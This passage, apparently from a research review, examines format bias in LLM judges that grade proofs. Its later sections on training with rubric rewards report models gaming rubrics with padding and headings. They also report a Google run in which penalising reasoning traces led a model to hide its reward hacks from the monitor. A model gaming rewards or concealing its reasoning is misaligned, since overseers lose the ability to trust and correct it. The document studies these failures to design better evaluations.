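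The number of pairs needed depends on the true shift. With a standard deviation of 1.0 and a margin of 0.25, about 140 pairs give an 80% chance of passing if format has no effect. If the true shift is 0.10, the same chance requires about 275 pairs.

Repeated grading can reduce this number. Suppose the variance is 1.0, of which 0.8 comes from random error in the judge's scores and 0.2 from real differences in how solutions respond to format. Averaging five grades of each version cuts the variance to 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36 and the standard deviation to 0.6. Fifty pairs with a mean shift of 0.10 would then give an interval of −0.04 to 0.24 and pass.

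These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Two hundred pairs from 20 problems usually carry less information than 200 pairs from 200 problems, because a judge may respond similarly to solutions of the same problem. Computing the interval by repeatedly resampling whole problems can account for this. Repeated grades of one solution don't count as extra pairs either. Separate intervals for weak and strong solutions are also useful, because opposite shifts in the two groups can average to zero.

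Researchers have set margins in several ways. *GENIE* (2026), which tests whether measures of novelty change when someone paraphrases a text, uses 0.2 standard deviations of the original scores. If proof scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the margin is half a point. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets the margin as a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the natural variation among human annotators. This ties the margin to disagreement that people already tolerate, but it works poorly for format effects in a subject like law, where graders disagree widely. The margin would be wide enough to allow a large bias that always favours the same solvers.

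A margin in points is easier to interpret. With a margin of 0.25, for example, one solution in four could gain a whole point. That may be acceptable for homework feedback but not for an exam with a pass mark.

The grader has to fix the margin before seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin that each result would have passed. The paper states that these figures only rule out larger effects and don't establish equivalence. In one replication the figure was 0.427, and the paper calls that result inconclusive.

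### When a language model has to rewrite the solution

A program can remove step numbers, but turning a bulleted argument into flowing prose usually takes a language model. The model may also correct typos and improve the wording, so comparing the original with the rewrite measures the combined effect of all these changes. When Ryu and colleagues added a moderate level of typos to passages, GPT-5.4 changed 1.7% of its verdicts and Llama 3.1 8B changed 10.7%. Such effects don't necessarily average out. In three of the four judges tested, surface noise turned verdicts of "neutral" into "biased" significantly more often than the reverse.

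Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, remove this bias by rewriting twice. To see why it works, write the judge's score as

f(W, Z) + g(ξ).

Here W is the format (1 for numbered steps, 0 for plain prose), Z is everything the rewriter leaves alone, including the reasoning, and ξ is everything else it may change, such as typos. Start with a numbered solution, have the model rewrite it as plain prose, and then have it rewrite the result with numbered steps again. The three scores are:

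- original: f(1, Z) + g(ξ)
- first rewrite: f(0, Z) + g(ξ′)
- second rewrite: f(1, Z) + g(ξ″)

Subtracting the first rewrite from the original gives

[f(1, Z) − f(0, Z)] + [g(ξ) − g(ξ′)].

The first bracket is the effect of format and the second is the bias from the other changes. Subtracting the first rewrite from the second rewrite gives

[f(1, Z) − f(0, Z)] + [g(ξ″) − g(ξ′)].

If the rewriter makes the same kinds of incidental changes in both directions, the last bracket averages zero.

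For example, suppose a sound solution gets 6 points in plain, clean prose, numbering adds 0.2, and typos subtract 1. A numbered original with typos gets 5.2. The plain rewrite has no typos and gets 6.0, so comparing it with the original makes numbering seem to lower the score by 0.8. The second rewrite, which is numbered and has no typos, gets 6.2. Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the second's gives the correct effect of +0.2. If the original is plain prose, the first rewrite is the numbered one, so one subtracts the second rewrite's score from the first's.

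Reber and colleagues validated the method in two settings where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In the first, they added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel. A reward model (a model that scores text for use in training) should penalise the typos but not the first letter. Starting with a vowel appeared to lower the score both when they compared vowel reviews with the others and when they compared originals with single rewrites, and both errors grew as they added more typos. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. In one review, the original scored −7.6 and both rewrites scored −5.6, so the whole change came from correcting the typos.

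The second test used a classifier that estimates whether a review is positive, a judgment that should depend little on length. The researchers selected reviews so that length and positive sentiment became increasingly correlated. As the correlation grew, a simple comparison of long and short reviews showed a larger effect of length. The estimate from a single rewrite stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while the estimate from a double rewrite remained stable. On leading reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger effects of length than double rewriting did, which suggests that much of the models' apparent preference for long answers came from other differences between the texts.

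The method depends on two assumptions that may fail for proofs. The first is that the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the format. A model that adds numbered steps might also add justifications, which it wouldn't do when removing numbers. The second is that the side effects and the format affect the score independently. The third judge in the table above breaks this assumption, because numbering raises its score only when an argument is missing. If the rewriter repaired the gap in version D, both rewrites would contain a complete proof, and the comparison would show no effect of numbering even though numbering had raised the original's score. Reber and colleagues tested reward models and a classifier, not judges with a marking scheme. The rewrites therefore need a content check, and a program remains the better choice for any change it can make.

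### Why existing solutions are weaker evidence

A regression on existing scores needs no new texts. It compares solutions that happen to have numbered steps with solutions that don't, so its estimate can be misleading if better solvers also format better. Suppose numbered solutions deserve 5 points on average and unnumbered ones deserve 4, and the judge grades every solution correctly. The regression would attribute a full point to numbering, even though numbering had no effect on the judge's scores.

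Adjusting for expert grades helps but may not remove the problem, because those grades contain random error. Suppose the true quality of numbered and unnumbered solutions differs by δ on average, and a share r of the variation in expert grades within each group reflects true quality. The adjusted regression then still gives a false format effect of (1 − r)δ. With δ = 1 and r = 0.8, that is 0.2 points, most of the 0.25 margin. The experts may also respond to layout, in which case adjusting for their grades could hide part of format's real effect on the judge's scores.

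Comparing solutions by the same solver to the same problem removes some of these differences. But a model may number its steps when it has a clear plan and write loose paragraphs when it is struggling, so format could still correlate with quality. Regression is useful for choosing which formats to test, and it may be the only option when the judge is no longer available to grade new versions.

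## Does rewriting every solution into one format make the grading fairer?

If layout affects a judge's scores, one remedy is normalisation, in which a language model rewrites every solution into the same format before the judge sees it. There is no good evidence yet that this makes grades of reasoning fairer. There is also a risk that the model will fill a gap in a proof or drop an argument when rewriting it.

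### MathArena's pipeline

*Beyond Benchmarks* describes how the MathArena team used normalisation when grading models' proofs for the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview drafts a marking scheme for each problem, and people revise it.
2. The same model rewrites each proof in concise, formal language with standard notation. It removes repetition, such as a restatement of the problem, but has to leave the reasoning and any mistakes unchanged.
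3. Three judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 (all now superseded), grade the rewritten proof from 0 to 7. They can run code to check algebra and calculations.
4. If the three scores are within one point of one another, the lowest becomes the grade.
5. If they are further apart, each judge reads all three assessments and grades the proof again. The lowest of the new scores becomes the grade.
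6. People review every solution, with the judges' explanations to help them.

Scores of 7, 6 and 6 therefore give a grade of 6, while 7, 6 and 4 lead to a second round. A bug made the program accept scores up to two points apart, but the team recommends the one-point limit. Taking the lowest score makes sense if judges are usually too generous, which was the team's experience. It would make the error worse with judges that are too harsh, like those in the discrete mathematics exam described earlier.

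Some of the first marking schemes were so rigid that they excluded even minor variations of valid approaches. A correct proof could have lost points under these schemes in any format, so rewriting the solutions couldn't make the grading fair. The team had to revise most of the schemes by hand.

Each model attempted each problem four times, for a maximum of 168 points. For the three models the paper compares, the jury's total was within one point of the human-reviewed total. GPT-5.4 judging alone did equally well. The other two judges were too generous even though every proof had the same format. After human review, Claude Opus 4.6's proofs earned 47.0% of the points, but Gemini had given them 66.1% and Claude itself 58.9%. The jury and the reviewers agreed so closely partly because the reviewers read the judges' explanations. On the two geometry problems, the reviewers assumed that the judges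 had together found every relevant issue.

The team did not measure the effect of rewriting separately. The paper gives no scores for the original proofs, so we can't tell whether the grades would have been less accurate without rewriting. According to the rewriting prompt, the aim is to test graders for bias toward superficial style, but the paper reports no results from such a test.

Normalisation was worth trying because the human graders noticed clear differences in how models wrote. They found GPT-5.4's proofs easy to follow, while GLM 5's were often long-winded and Qwen3.5-397B's often omitted important details. A rewriter can remove GLM 5's wordiness, but if it adds the details Qwen left out, it changes what the judge is grading.

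### Judges make more mistakes on students' answers

Students' work varies more than models' work, so it might seem to need normalisation more. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested in *RealMath-Eval* whether students' work is harder for judges to grade. They collected 224 student answers from three sets of high-school exams, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. They then had several models, mostly small ones such as Qwen3-8B, write another 224 answers to the same problems while posing as students. Human experts graded both sets.

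Four judges, all now superseded, graded the answers using a reference solution that showed how many points each stage was worth. The table includes the mean squared error, which squares each difference before averaging, so a 3-point miss counts nine times as much as a 1-point miss.

| Judge | Mean squared error: students / models | Same score as experts: students / models | Off by 2 points or more: students / models |
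|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 / 1.42 | 37.9% / 57.8% | 26.3% / 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2.96 / 1.24 | 37.7% / 67.6% | 28.7% / 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 / 2.55 | 33.9% / 51.6% | 41.1% / 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 / 7.12 | 25.9% / 37.4% | 48.7% / 43.4% |

Every judge did worse on the students' answers, although the gap was small for DeepSeek, which graded both sets badly. Vague marking rules can't explain errors this large. When a second person regraded 50 of the students' answers, the two human scores were identical on 82% and differed by less than two points on the rest, with a mean squared error of 0.18.

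Mao and colleagues suggest that students' mistakes are harder to grade than models' because they are more varied and less like anything a model would write. They measured how well Qwen3-8B could predict each step of a flawed passage from the steps before it. The highest probability it gave to any token in the next step averaged 0.11 for students' passages and 0.33 for models'. The models' mistakes also formed tighter clusters in a numerical comparison of their meanings. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, since small models' mistakes may be easier to spot for other reasons.

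The researchers also classified 64 students' answers on which Gemini's score was at least two points off.

- **Severity of a mistake (26 answers).** Gemini often gave credit for later work that followed from an error, while the experts did not. One student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini identified the error but still awarded 11 points out of 14, compared with the experts' 2.
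- **Gaps in logic (20 answers).** One student checked only the first three terms of a sequence before concluding that it was geometric, and later made a mistake in a sum. Gemini gave 10 points and the experts gave 5.
- **Skipped steps and unusual presentation (18 answers).** One student cited the law of cosines and immediately wrote a = b = c = 3. Gemini took the citation to imply that the student had done the algebra, and gave 14 points where the experts gave 9.

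None of the 64 disagreements came from an unfamiliar but valid method. Most were about how many points to deduct for a known fault, which reformatting wouldn't change. Even the third group's example is a missing argument, like the one in version D of the running example.

New instructions didn't help much either. The original prompt already included an instruction to focus on mathematical understanding rather than formatting, and with it 28.7% of Gemini's scores were off by at least two points. That share rose to 33.9% when Gemini first had to continue an unclear answer in the student's own direction, to 34.8% when it had to verify each step before scoring, and to 31.2% when several copies voted. Showing the judge two graded answers to the same problem lowered Gemini's share slightly, to 26.0%, but raised Qwen's from 26.3% to 27.5%.

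### Rewriting the badly graded answers

To test whether presentation caused the misgrading, Mao and colleagues took 72 students' answers that the judge had scored wrong by at least two points and had a model rewrite them in textbook style. The model added step labels, standard notation and formal wording, but had to keep every error and omission. The researchers did not give it the problem, which made it harder for the model to complete or correct the answer.

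After rewriting, the scores for 64 of the 72 answers (88.9%) were still at least two points away from the experts' scores. The other eight were less than two points away, including two that matched exactly. The students' steps also became less predictable to Qwen3-8B, with their average probability falling from 0.11 to 0.06. The researchers conclude that the judges struggle with the reasoning, not just its surface form.

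That is a plausible reading for these answers, but the test can't show whether rewriting makes grading fairer overall. It included only answers that the judge had already misgraded, so it couldn't show whether rewriting makes accurate scores worse. Some of the eight improvements may also be due to chance. If regrading the same text brought one in ten misgraded answers within two points, about seven of the 72 would improve without rewriting. The two-point threshold can also hide progress, because an answer whose error fell from nine points to three would still count as a failure.

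The answers had also lost much of their original format before the test. The researchers had transcribed the handwriting, removed pages that were hard to read, corrected the transcripts with a model and translated them into English. The test therefore compares one cleaned-up version with another, and gives little evidence about the effect of crossed-out lines or work scattered across a page.

A better test would have the judge grade both the original and the rewrite of each answer in a random sample of all the answers. Grading the originals more than once would give a baseline for how much grades vary without rewriting. Comparing the grades with expert scores would show whether rewriting brought the judge closer to the right grade or only led it to make different mistakes.

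### How a rewriter can repair a proof

Like the segmenters described earlier, a rewriter can add a missing reason while tidying a text. Given version D and instructions to make it precise and formal, it might change the third step as follows:

- **Original:** The product k(k + 1) is even.
- **Rewrite:** One of the consecutive integers k and k + 1 is even, so k(k + 1) = 2m for some integer m.

The rewriter then adjusts the last step to match, writing n² − 1 = 4 · 2m = 8m. The result is version A, so even a judge that follows the marking scheme perfectly will give it 7 points instead of 4.

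A rewriter that tries to be concise can instead make a solution worse. It might shorten A's third step to "k(k + 1) is even" because the reason seems obvious, which turns A into D and lowers the score by three points. In a longer solution, it might delete the remark that an earlier approach failed, so that an abandoned claim looks like part of the final argument. The MathArena prompt requires the rewriter to keep such remarks.

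Withholding the problem, as Mao and colleagues did, gives only limited protection, because a capable model can work out from D what the solver was trying to prove and supply the missing reason.

Even rare repairs can do more harm than the format effect that normalisation is meant to remove. Suppose numbered steps add 0.2 points to a score, and rewriting removes this advantage. If the rewriter also fills a gap worth 3 points in one out of 15 incomplete proofs, it raises their average score by 0.2 points. Complete proofs gain nothing, so the score difference between good and bad solvers shrinks.

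*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how often rewriting changes content. DeepSeek-V3, now an old model, rewrote research ideas in different styles, and two people compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. They judged that about 93% kept the scientific substance. In the style closest to normalisation, which removes rhetorical flourishes, 38 of 40 did (95%). The rate could be higher or lower for proofs, where a single added clause can be worth several points.

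### Checking the rewrites

One way to check a rewrite is to list every claim in the original and in the rewrite, along with the reason given for each, and look for anything that appears in only one list. Comparing the claims alone would miss the repair, because versions A and D both claim that k(k + 1) is even.

A program can do part of this by comparing the formulas. The rewrite of D contains 2m and 8m, which don't appear in the original, so the program would flag it for review. It would miss a repair made only in words, such as "since one of them is even". A language model can look for those, but preferably not the model that did the rewriting, because it may classify its own addition as a harmless clarification.

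People should also read a sample of the pairs. The sample should include many incomplete solutions, because those are the only ones a rewriter can repair, and some complete ones, to check whether the rewriter dropped any arguments. The MathArena team checked by hand that its rewriter followed the instructions reliably, but did not give an error rate.

The third check is to grade both versions and record the points for each criterion. With D, the evenness score would rise from 0 to 3 while the other two stayed the same, so a reviewer would know exactly which part to compare. If the rewrite changed the content, the grade should come from the original. If the content is the same, the difference comes from format or random variation, and an equivalence test can show whether the average shift is acceptably small. Equal scores don't guarantee that the rewrite is faithful, since a judge that overlooked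 the gap in D would give both versions 7.

### Telling the judge about style

Ji and colleagues developed a method that leaves the text unchanged, which removes the risk that rewriting will correct a solution's mistakes. A small model called SciStyleExtractor writes a note for the judge about the text's style. The note includes the name of the style, an estimate of how far it is from neutral, and what the judge should disregard, such as wordiness. The judge then grades the original text with the note beside it.

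To train the extractor, the researchers gave one copy of a judge an ideal note and another copy the extractor's note. They kept the judge fixed and adjusted the extractor until the second copy's scores resembled the first's.

They tested the method on 600 research ideas from machine-learning papers, with 15 variants of each. Some variants changed only the style, while others removed substance, added a logical flaw or added useful detail. The table averages the results over three settings with different amounts of background literature. The style effect is the average absolute difference in score between a restyled idea and a plain paraphrase, so lower is better. The other two columns show how often the judge gave the higher score to the idea with more substance, first in general and then when the weaker idea had persuasive wording.

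| Judge | Style effect: before → after | Stronger idea scored higher: before → after | Same, against persuasive wording: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 80% → 89% | 90% → 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 14% → 57% | 12% → 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 46% → 88% | 57% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 62% → 69% | 63% → 83% |

The extractor mainly helped the judges tell good ideas from bad ones, and all four improved at this. It reduced their average style effect only from 0.57 to 0.50, and it made the two larger judges more sensitive to style. Telling the judges to consider style did little. Notes from a large model without special training raised the style effect to 1.00, apparently because the judges overcorrected.

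The researchers think that OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, looked stable in one setting only because it gave nearly everything the same score. Its style effect was 0.08, but it never scored the stronger idea higher.

Using the method on proofs would require new training data and a new test, because wording that is unnecessary in a research pitch may be a necessary reason in a proof. If the extractor flagged the clause about consecutive integers in version A for the judge to ignore, the judge might withhold the points for evenness.

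### Adjusting scores for measured sensitivity

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, leave both the text and the prompt alone and adjust the scores afterwards. They first have a judge grade a set of texts and slightly altered versions of them. From these they calculate the judge's sensitivity, Δ, which is the square root of the average squared change in the scores. They then pull every score toward a central value and add a little random noise:

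adjusted score = α × score + (1 − α) × centre + noise,

where α is between 0 and 1. The user chooses a tolerance τ and a failure probability δ. The method guarantees that a change of the measured kind will move the adjusted scores by more than τ with a probability of at most δ. This requires

α × Δ × √(2/δ) < τ.

For a single score with Δ = 0.3, τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, α has to be below 0.118. With α = 0.1 and a centre of 3.5, version A's 7 becomes 3.85 and version D's 4 becomes 3.55, so the gap shrinks from three points to 0.3. The formula for the noise then allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.013 points but sets no minimum. Since noise only makes repeated scores differ more, the guarantee comes from the shrinking.

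Shrinking the scores doesn't correct an unfair ranking. If a judge gives 6 points to version D and 5 to version B, as in the earlier example of bias, their adjusted scores are 3.75 and 3.65 before noise, so version D, the incomplete proof, still ranks higher. Shrinking reduces the effect of format and the real differences in quality by the same factor. The adjusted scores do show readers that small differences deserve little weight, but a pass mark would need the same adjustment.

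Feuer and colleagues tested the method on 500 difficult chat questions with four older judges: GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the adjusted results had correlations of 61% to 99% with the original rankings, mostly above 80%. The method needs no human grades and gives every text a score.

The guarantee covers only the texts that the judge graded and biases no larger than the ones measured. The estimate of Δ can be too low if it comes from only a few altered versions, or too high if a model changed the content while producing them. The researchers do not claim that the adjusted scores are accurate. They correlate these scores with the judge's own earlier ones, so a high correlation means that the method preserved the judge's ranking, including its mistakes.

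## What changes when the scores are used to train a model?

A developer can use a judge's scores as the reward for training a model. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the judge scores them, and the training program makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that scored well. The judge's mistakes then affect how the model writes future solutions, as well as how existing ones are graded. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that imperfect scoring only adds noise when the answers are fixed, but that any systematic error becomes an incentive in training. The paper understates the problem with fixed answers, since a judge that favours numbered steps can rank those wrongly too. But it is right that training makes such a preference more serious.

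### How a small preference grows

Many recent studies train models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each solution with others to the same problem:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Solutions with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight sound proofs of the theorem in the running example, four with numbered steps and four without. The judge gives the numbered ones 6.9 and the others 6.8. The mean is 6.85 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would still be +1 and −1 if numbering added a full point, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap.

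Now suppose that half of the proofs in each format lack the evenness argument and score three points lower. The standard deviation rises to about 1.5, so completeness changes the advantage by 2 and numbering by only 0.07. Format therefore matters most when the solutions are otherwise equally good, which happens more often as the model improves.

Rounding to whole points can hide the score gap between the sound proofs, but if numbering makes a 7 even slightly more likely, numbered solutions will still have a higher average advantage.

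The effect also accumulates. If a model numbers its steps in 10% of solutions and each update multiplies the odds of numbering by 1.05, it will number them in about 94% of solutions after 100 updates, even if its reasoning doesn't improve. These figures are only illustrative, but in an experiment by Xie and colleagues, a model did change its layout to gain reward, learning to put all its reasoning under a single heading.

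A program can remove step numbers and decorative headings before the judge reads each solution, so that adding them can't raise the reward. It has to keep headings that carry part of the argument.

### Separate criteria or one overall score?

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of turning the same rubric into a reward. In one, GPT-4o mini gave a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion separately, and a program combined the verdicts using the weighted sum described earlier. In the other, GPT-4o mini read the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10.

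The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, now an old model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, stronger models used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items. The researchers tested the trained model on HealthBench, which has 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

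Both methods improved on the original model, and the overall score gave the strongest results. It also beat an overall score given without a rubric, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Those gains measure the benefit of adding a rubric, not the difference between the two ways of using one.

The two approaches also differed in more than how they combined verdicts. The separate verdicts were all-or-nothing, and the researchers chose the weights by hand (1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one). The overall judge saw the labels but not the weights, and could give intermediate scores. Gunjal and colleagues consider fixed weights brittle but easier to interpret. GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain there may come from habits that suit this judge. This is less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond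 because its questions have answer keys.

A smaller experiment on medical conversations varied the information available to a judge that gave overall scores. The trained model scored 23.9% when the judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, 31.7% when it had a reference answer, 32.0% when it had a rubric written without a reference answer, and 35.9% when it had a rubric written from one. As in the studies of agreement with experts, much of the benefit came from telling the judge what a good answer to that particular question contains.

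### How easy points replace essential ones

Suppose a training rubric keeps the three criteria of the running example, worth 3, 3 and 1 points, and adds three optional ones worth a point each, for a maximum of 10: checking the result for n = 5, naming the method of proof and mentioning a related theorem. Version B, the complete proof, meets none of the optional criteria and gets 7. Version D lacks the evenness argument and gets 4, but it also gets 7 if it adds three sentences, one for each optional criterion.

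This is called compensation. A point adds the same amount to a weighted sum however hard it is to earn, so a model that can't reliably prove the evenness claim can raise its reward faster by adding the extras.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this pattern in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a weighted sum of separate verdicts, then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade its answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage measures how well an answer meets the detailed criteria for its case, and is the kind of score that training was meant to raise. Appropriateness is the score on broader, physician-written criteria that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

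Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were about four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for this case. One criterion was that the referral must not be buried in verbose text.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore earn a higher reward by dropping its main recommendation and adding a medical term.

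The fall in appropriateness was measured with a language model's grades, but it has some independent support. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65 on a balanced F1 measure). In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of the medical pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 94%.

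Training didn't make answers worse in every subject. In creative and other writing, both judges, DeepSeek and Luna, almost always preferred the trained model. In science, DeepSeek preferred the trained model in 99% of decided pairs, but Luna preferred the untrained one in 90%.

The science rubrics resemble a marking scheme for a proof because they often require a derivation and usually gave no credit for merely naming an item. Appropriateness still fell by 11.2 points in science, compared with 28.9 in a matching medical test. The rubrics gave credit for correct material that nobody had requested, so a model could gain reward by writing more.

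### Grouping criteria that must all hold

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy called ProRubric, which gathers the criteria into two to five groups. An answer gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. A language model writes a description of each group before training, and the judge then gives one verdict per group.

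Grouping criteria rewards a model most for improving the step it most often misses. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting the factoring right, a 20% chance of proving evenness and a 90% chance of drawing the conclusion properly, all independent. With a weighted sum, raising either of the first two chances by 10 percentage points adds 0.3 points to the expected reward. If the three criteria form a group worth 7 points, the same improvement adds 0.57 points for evenness but only 0.13 for factoring, because better factoring earns nothing when the evenness argument is missing, as it usually is.

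The researchers compared ProRubric with several simpler changes. Each trained result is the average of three training runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate verdicts | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
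| Groups of criteria in their original words | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the original list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and different weights barely helped, so neither length nor poorly chosen weights can explain most of the fall. Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the loss. One overall score did as well as ProRubric, consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' result. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group also reached 36.3, so the medical results don't show that criteria have to be all-or-nothing. The benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

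In science, rewriting the groups did help. With them, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while a single overall score and groups in the original wording each recovered at most 3.2. This is a reason to write groups for proofs that describe a complete argument instead of just listing the old criteria together.

None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. ProRubric still adds up the scores of different groups, so adding material can still raise the total, and the model trained with it wrote answers averaging 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. The two measures can improve together, however. Training the model to imitate example answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and also improved coverage.

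Developers can't detect this kind of failure from a rising reward, so they need a separate measure from the start of training. In one set of runs, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

### Gates and dependent criteria

A gate withholds the reward unless a solution meets the essential criteria. Yu and colleagues use one for questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional and gets a score from 0 to 1. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria get only partial credit. Otherwise the reward is the usual weighted sum, so additional criteria can raise the reward only for solutions that pass the gate.

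A softer approach is to model how criteria depend on one another. GEAR, the method from Lv and colleagues described earlier, reduces the credit for a criterion when the solution fails another criterion it depends on. It can also switch a criterion off. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice.

The table applies each rule to the ten-point rubric. The grouped rule puts the three proof criteria in one group and the three extras in another. The gate treats all three proof criteria as essential. GEAR treats evenness as a strong prerequisite for the conclusion.

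| Rule | B: complete proof | D: no evenness argument | D with three extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Groups that must all hold | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Gate on essential criteria | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GEAR | 7 | 3.2 | 6.2 |

The gate prevents compensation completely here, but it gives D the same reward as a blank page. If the model can't yet prove evenness, all its attempts may get zero, and GRPO then has no differences to learn from. ProRubric found a similar problem when it put every criterion into one group: about two thirds of the sets of answers it compared in training received identical rewards.

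A gate also magnifies the judge's mistakes, since wrongly failing one essential criterion is enough to give a sound solution zero.

Lv and colleagues compared a plain weighted sum, hard gates and GEAR on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 with the weighted sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with GEAR, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 66.6, 64.1 and 73.9. Hard gates did worse than the weighted sum they were meant to improve on. But rubric-graded benchmarks can miss the harm that compensation does, as the coverage scores in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did, so these averages don't settle which method produces the best answers.

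In the running example, GEAR also leaves most of the compensation in place. D with three extras gets 6.2 points because checking n = 5 doesn't depend on the evenness argument. GEAR would reduce the credit for the extras only if its graph made them depend on that argument.

The method from Yu and colleagues produced better models than training on final answers alone. Across 15 benchmarks, the average for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher, depending on the training data. Those gains come from the whole method, which also uses a program to check answers wherever possible, so they don't show how much the gate contributed.

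### Unusable output and preferred headings

Yu and colleagues' second gate, for format, sets the reward to zero if an answer gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages. A separate rule does the same for answers over the length limit. These conditions concern whether the answer is usable. Versions A and B of the running example both pass, and changing the layout of either would not raise its reward.

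A reward for preferred headings works differently, because it gives A more than B for the same argument. Training can increase the model's use of headings whether the preference is written in the rubric or is an unstated habit of the judge. A rule that gave zero to any proof without numbered steps would also be a layout preference, even if the developer called it a gate.

Some training programs need a particular format, such as a final answer in a box that a parser can find. The prompt should then ask for it, and the reward should check only whether it is present. Extra boxes or headings should earn nothing.

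### Final write-ups and private reasoning

A developer also has to decide whether to give the judge the model's reasoning trace when it assigns the reward. Training a model to include a missing argument in the final write-up improves what the reader gets. Users may never see the trace, but it is useful partly as evidence of how the model reached its answer, and a reward that depends on what the trace contains can make that evidence less reliable.

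Suppose a model writes "I can't prove that k(k + 1) is even, so I'll just assert it" in its trace, then submits version D as its final proof. If the judge deducts points for the remark, the model may learn to leave it out and still submit version D. If the judge sees only the write-up, D loses three points for the missing argument, and the model isn't rewarded for hiding the remark.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

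*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives more detail. The 61% refers to how often the model used words related to reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Meanwhile, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number of hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so anyone counting suspicious words would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

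This run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. That is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking.

A developer can still have a judge read traces to find errors or detect shortcuts, as long as its verdicts don't affect the reward. For training, it is safer to remove the trace and have the judge grade only the final write-up.
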